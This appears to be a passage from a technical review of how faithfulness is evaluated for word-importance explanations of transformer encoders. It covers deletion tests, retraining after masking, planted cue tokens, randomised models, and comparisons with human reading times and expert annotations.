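Most of Contrast-CAT's lead comes from the selection step. Without it, the method scores 0.556 in the first column, just ahead of TIS. Selecting scores with a deletion test is a legitimate way to build an explanation, but a good result on another deletion test is then weak evidence that the method is better, since any competitor could select its scores the same way.

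The row for attention times gradient is also suspicious. Removing the tokens this method ranks lowest does nearly ten times as much damage as removing those it ranks highest. Reversing the ranking swaps the two columns, giving 0.689 and 0.071, about the same as Contrast-CAT. A sign error in the baseline, such as using the gradient of a loss instead of a class score, would produce this pattern. On a fifth dataset, of news topics, the reversed ranking would score 0.379, against 0.434 for Contrast-CAT. The comparison therefore doesn't show that gradient-weighted attention is a poor method.

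Rollout did not generally improve on last-layer attention in these tests. Across BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on all five datasets, last-layer attention did better in 10 of the 15 model-dataset pairs when the highest-scoring tokens were removed first. Both methods can do worse than chance. For RoBERTa on film-review sentences, removing rollout's highest-scoring tokens first gave 0.195, while removing its lowest-scoring tokens first gave 0.443. For last-layer attention, the figures were 0.260 and 0.323.

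Han and colleagues also checked whether each method ranks the tokens differently for different classes. The rank correlation between classes was 1.00 for last-layer attention and rollout, which don't depend on the class, and below 0.05 for Contrast-CAT. This check is useful for explaining a class, and for search one can compare the scores for two unrelated documents. But when there are only two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the result depends heavily on whether a method gives signed scores. A score for the embedding as a whole doesn't depend on a class, so this check shouldn't count against it.

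### Retraining after removal

A deletion test gives the model texts with missing words, which may be unlike any it saw in training. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, avoid this with Recursive ROAR. They mask the tokens with the highest scores, retrain the model on the masked texts and measure its performance. They then recompute the scores and repeat the process with more tokens masked. If the scores are accurate, performance should fall faster than when they mask random tokens. Recomputing the scores helps when words are redundant, because a model retrained without "cheap" may start to rely on "budget".

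One study tested four word-importance methods on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and a recurrent model with attention. How faithful a method appeared depended on both the model and the task, which contradicts earlier evaluations. A method's good result on one classifier is therefore weak evidence that it will be faithful on another.

For an embedding, a user could train a copy of the encoder to reproduce the original embeddings from masked texts. The user would then mask the top-scoring words in new texts, or the same number of random words, and compare how closely the copy's embeddings match the originals in each case.

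The main weakness is that retraining produces a different model, so the test measures how much useful information the masked words contained, whether or not the original model used it. Predictable words such as "hot" in "hot air balloons" can therefore look unimportant, as they do with input marginalisation. The retrained model can also learn to predict the class from the positions of the masks, for example if a method always picks the last word for one class and the first word for the other. The test also takes a lot of compute, since ten masking levels, five random seeds and four methods require 200 training runs.

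*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) replaces the repeated retraining with a single round of fine-tuning that includes masked texts, so that masked texts are no longer unusual inputs for the model. Of the nine methods tested, those that use masking became consistently more faithful. This result supports training a model with masks before relying on its mask-based scores. However, the test also masks words, so it favours these methods for the same reason that a deletion test favours leave-one-out.

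### Planted cue words

Researchers can also create a case in which they know the answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe a procedure for classifiers:

1. Add new tokens to the vocabulary and choose a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Insert them at random positions in copies of real texts, set the labels by the rule, and add these copies to the training data. The dataset grows by 20%.
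3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that contain the cue. The first model should be right almost every time and the second only half the time, which confirms that the first relies on the cue.
5. Score the tokens and count how many of the planted ones come out on top.

They used three rules to set the label: a single token decided it, a token counted only if a second one was also present, or the order of two tokens decided it. For the last two rules, they also put single cue tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone did not predict the label. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, averaged over two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments.

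| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients from mask tokens | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, LIME with 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recurrent model, gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Recurrent model, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

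LIME finds single tokens almost perfectly in BERT but misses a quarter of the tokens when the rule involves two. Gradient times input finds single tokens perfectly in the recurrent model but does poorly in BERT. Someone who tested only one model with one simple cue would therefore have recommended methods that fail elsewhere. Bastings and colleagues didn't propose any of the methods they compared, but they ran each experiment only once.

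Small choices within a method affected the results as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking its norm lowered the result for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. On the longer film reviews, Integrated Gradients found 99% of single cues with a baseline of mask tokens and 28% with a baseline of padding tokens.

With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and gradient times input gave identical results for BERT. We would expect this when normalisation follows the input vectors, since the gradients then keep their direction along the whole path from zero.

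The gradient norm ranks first for BERT on the planted texts, but in Zhou and Shah's deletion test on RoBERTa it beat only the random order. The models differ, but the deletion test also requires a score to separate words that support the predicted class from words that oppose it. A gradient norm has no sign, so it can rank opposing words highly, and removing those words raises the probability of the class. The planted texts don't require this distinction because the cue alone decides the label. The missing sign also isn't a problem when measuring how far an embedding moves, regardless of direction.

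A method that perfectly identifies a simple cue may still miss harder ones. Zhou and Shah also trained models on random labels that matched small changes in ordinary words, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other. On average, they replaced 27% of the words in a text. SHAP did best but identified only 65% of the words involved, compared with 40% for leave-one-out and 27% for a random order. However, it is uncertain which words a method should identify, because the cues are redundant and the model may need only a few of them.

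One could test whether the scores are faithful by inserting one of two new tokens into each text and training the encoder to place texts with the same token close together, regardless of their other content. The similarity of new pairs should then depend on whether their tokens match, whereas the tokens should have no such effect in an encoder trained without these texts. A faithful explanation of the similarity would rank the token first in both texts. Vasileiou and Eberle ran an earlier test of this kind with a BERT model that counts matching nouns, so the correct answer for each pair of words was known.

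### Models with random weights or random labels

Another check compares the scores with those from an untrained encoder. It keeps the tokenizer and architecture, replaces the trained parameters with random numbers, scores the same texts and correlates the two rankings. It works for embeddings without changes, since an untrained encoder also returns an embedding. A high correlation suggests that the scores reflect something other than training, such as position or the number of pieces in a word. For example, if attention is spread evenly and a word's score is the sum of its pieces' scores, "ailments" ranks first in any BERT model because it has the most pieces. A low correlation proves little, because random scores would also produce one.

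For attention weights, part of the result can be predicted without an experiment. The weights in the last layer depend only on the vectors that enter it and on its query and key parameters. Randomising that layer's value matrices and feed-forward network would scramble the embedding but leave every attention weight unchanged, so raw attention and rollout would give the same scores. First-layer attention would stay the same even if all eleven layers above it were randomised.

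In a related check, Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers on texts with random labels. Each text had 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order, and the classifiers did no better than chance on new texts. Over many texts, the top-scoring token should therefore fall equally often on every position. They measured how far the actual distribution was from this even one with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They averaged the distance over ten random seeds and six gradient-based and perturbation-based methods, none of them attention-based.

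| Artificial texts | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Token bias, BERT | Token bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Many punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT shows less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets and more bias towards particular tokens on all three. Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in BERT, between 0.39 and 0.53. The planted tokens suggest that gradients may still find a strong cue when there is one, but when the model has nothing to rely on, the token with the highest score tends to depend on position.

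Sufficiency and comprehensiveness missed this completely. Both were close to zero for all six methods, including plain gradients. If removing any token barely changes the output, no ranking can look bad. (Kamp and colleagues' prose swaps the definitions of the two measures, but their formulas are right.)

A second experiment used real sentences and classifiers that had learned to detect statements about causes. Each text joined three sentences of the same class, and the data included all six orders, so without bias the highest-scoring word should come from each position a third of the time. In BERT, it came slightly more often from the last sentence. For causal texts in ModernBERT, the bias ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP.

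The experiment can't rule out that the classifier itself relies more on late sentences. But LIME and SHAP explained the same ModernBERT classifiers, so the difference between their results must come from the methods.

### Agreement between methods

On the artificial texts, the method that differed most from the other five also had the strongest position bias, for both models and all three datasets. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an outlying explanation is more likely to be unreliable. That is a reasonable warning sign, but agreement between methods doesn't show that they are reliable, because four of the six use gradients and can share the same fault.

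Two scores can also agree because both track a simple property of the word, such as its rarity. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with rarity and they are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. This concern applies to Abnar and Zuidema's correlations for rollout and to GlobEnc's agreement with gradients. Such evaluations should report how much agreement is left after accounting for word length, frequency and position. Any remaining agreement shows only that the two methods measure something similar, and both could still be wrong about the encoder.

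### Agreement with readers

Some researchers compare importance scores with the time people spend looking at each word. Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022) did this for readers of English, Dutch, German and Russian in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*. They computed four kinds of scores from monolingual BERT models and a multilingual one, dropped the special tokens and summed the scores of each word's pieces. They then calculated the rank correlation between the words' scores and their total reading times within each sentence.

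Gradient saliency, first-layer attention and attention flow all matched readers well, with correlations of about 0.5 for Dutch, Russian and an English novel, and 0.8 for German. Last-layer attention matched them less well. Single-language models matched readers slightly better than the multilingual one did, mainly with first-layer attention and attention flow. The choice of texts seemed to matter more than the language, since the results for the English novel were closer to those for its Dutch translation than to those for other English texts.

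Word length explains much of this match. In German, the number of letters in a word had a correlation of 0.85 with reading time, higher than any of the model's scores. The German sentences came from science textbooks, where words are long, and summing the scores of a word's pieces gives higher scores to the long, rare words that people take longest to read. In a regression, the model's scores added information beyond word length and frequency, so those two factors don't fully explain the match.

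People look longer at a word because it is long, rare or hard to fit into the sentence, so reading times are the same whichever encoder is being explained. If two encoders rely on different words, a method whose scores always matched reading times would be wrong about at least one of them. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, attention matched eye movements more closely for chatbot answers that readers preferred, which also suggests that the match depends on the reader as well as the model.

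Brandl and colleagues tested both how well importance scores match human reading and how faithful they are to the model. Attention flow matched reading times much better than scores from two small networks trained from scratch. The researchers then fed words to a fine-tuned BERT classifier in order of importance and tracked how quickly it recovered the correct class. It did so faster with the small networks' scores than with attention flow from any of the transformers. Fine-tuning BERT on the readers' task changed what the model computes, but the match with their eye movements stayed about the same.

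Comparing the scores with human annotations of important words raises the same problem. In the media-bias classifiers of Chen and colleagues, rollout was no better than last-layer attention at ranking the words that experts had marked. With standard training, rollout scored between 0.43 and 0.52 across the four models, while guessing gives 0.5. Gradient-weighted attention did better, but this comparison measures only plausibility.

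Chen and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, and only for attention heads. They masked the words that experts had marked, ran the model, and then restored the original outputs of up to 30 heads. They used a simple classifier on the final [CLS] vector to measure how much of the original prediction came back. Because the classifier needs only that vector, the same test would work for an embedding model. Across eight combinations of model and training, higher agreement with the experts was not associated with better recovery. RoBERTa had some of the highest agreement but often recovered little, while several BERT models showed the opposite.
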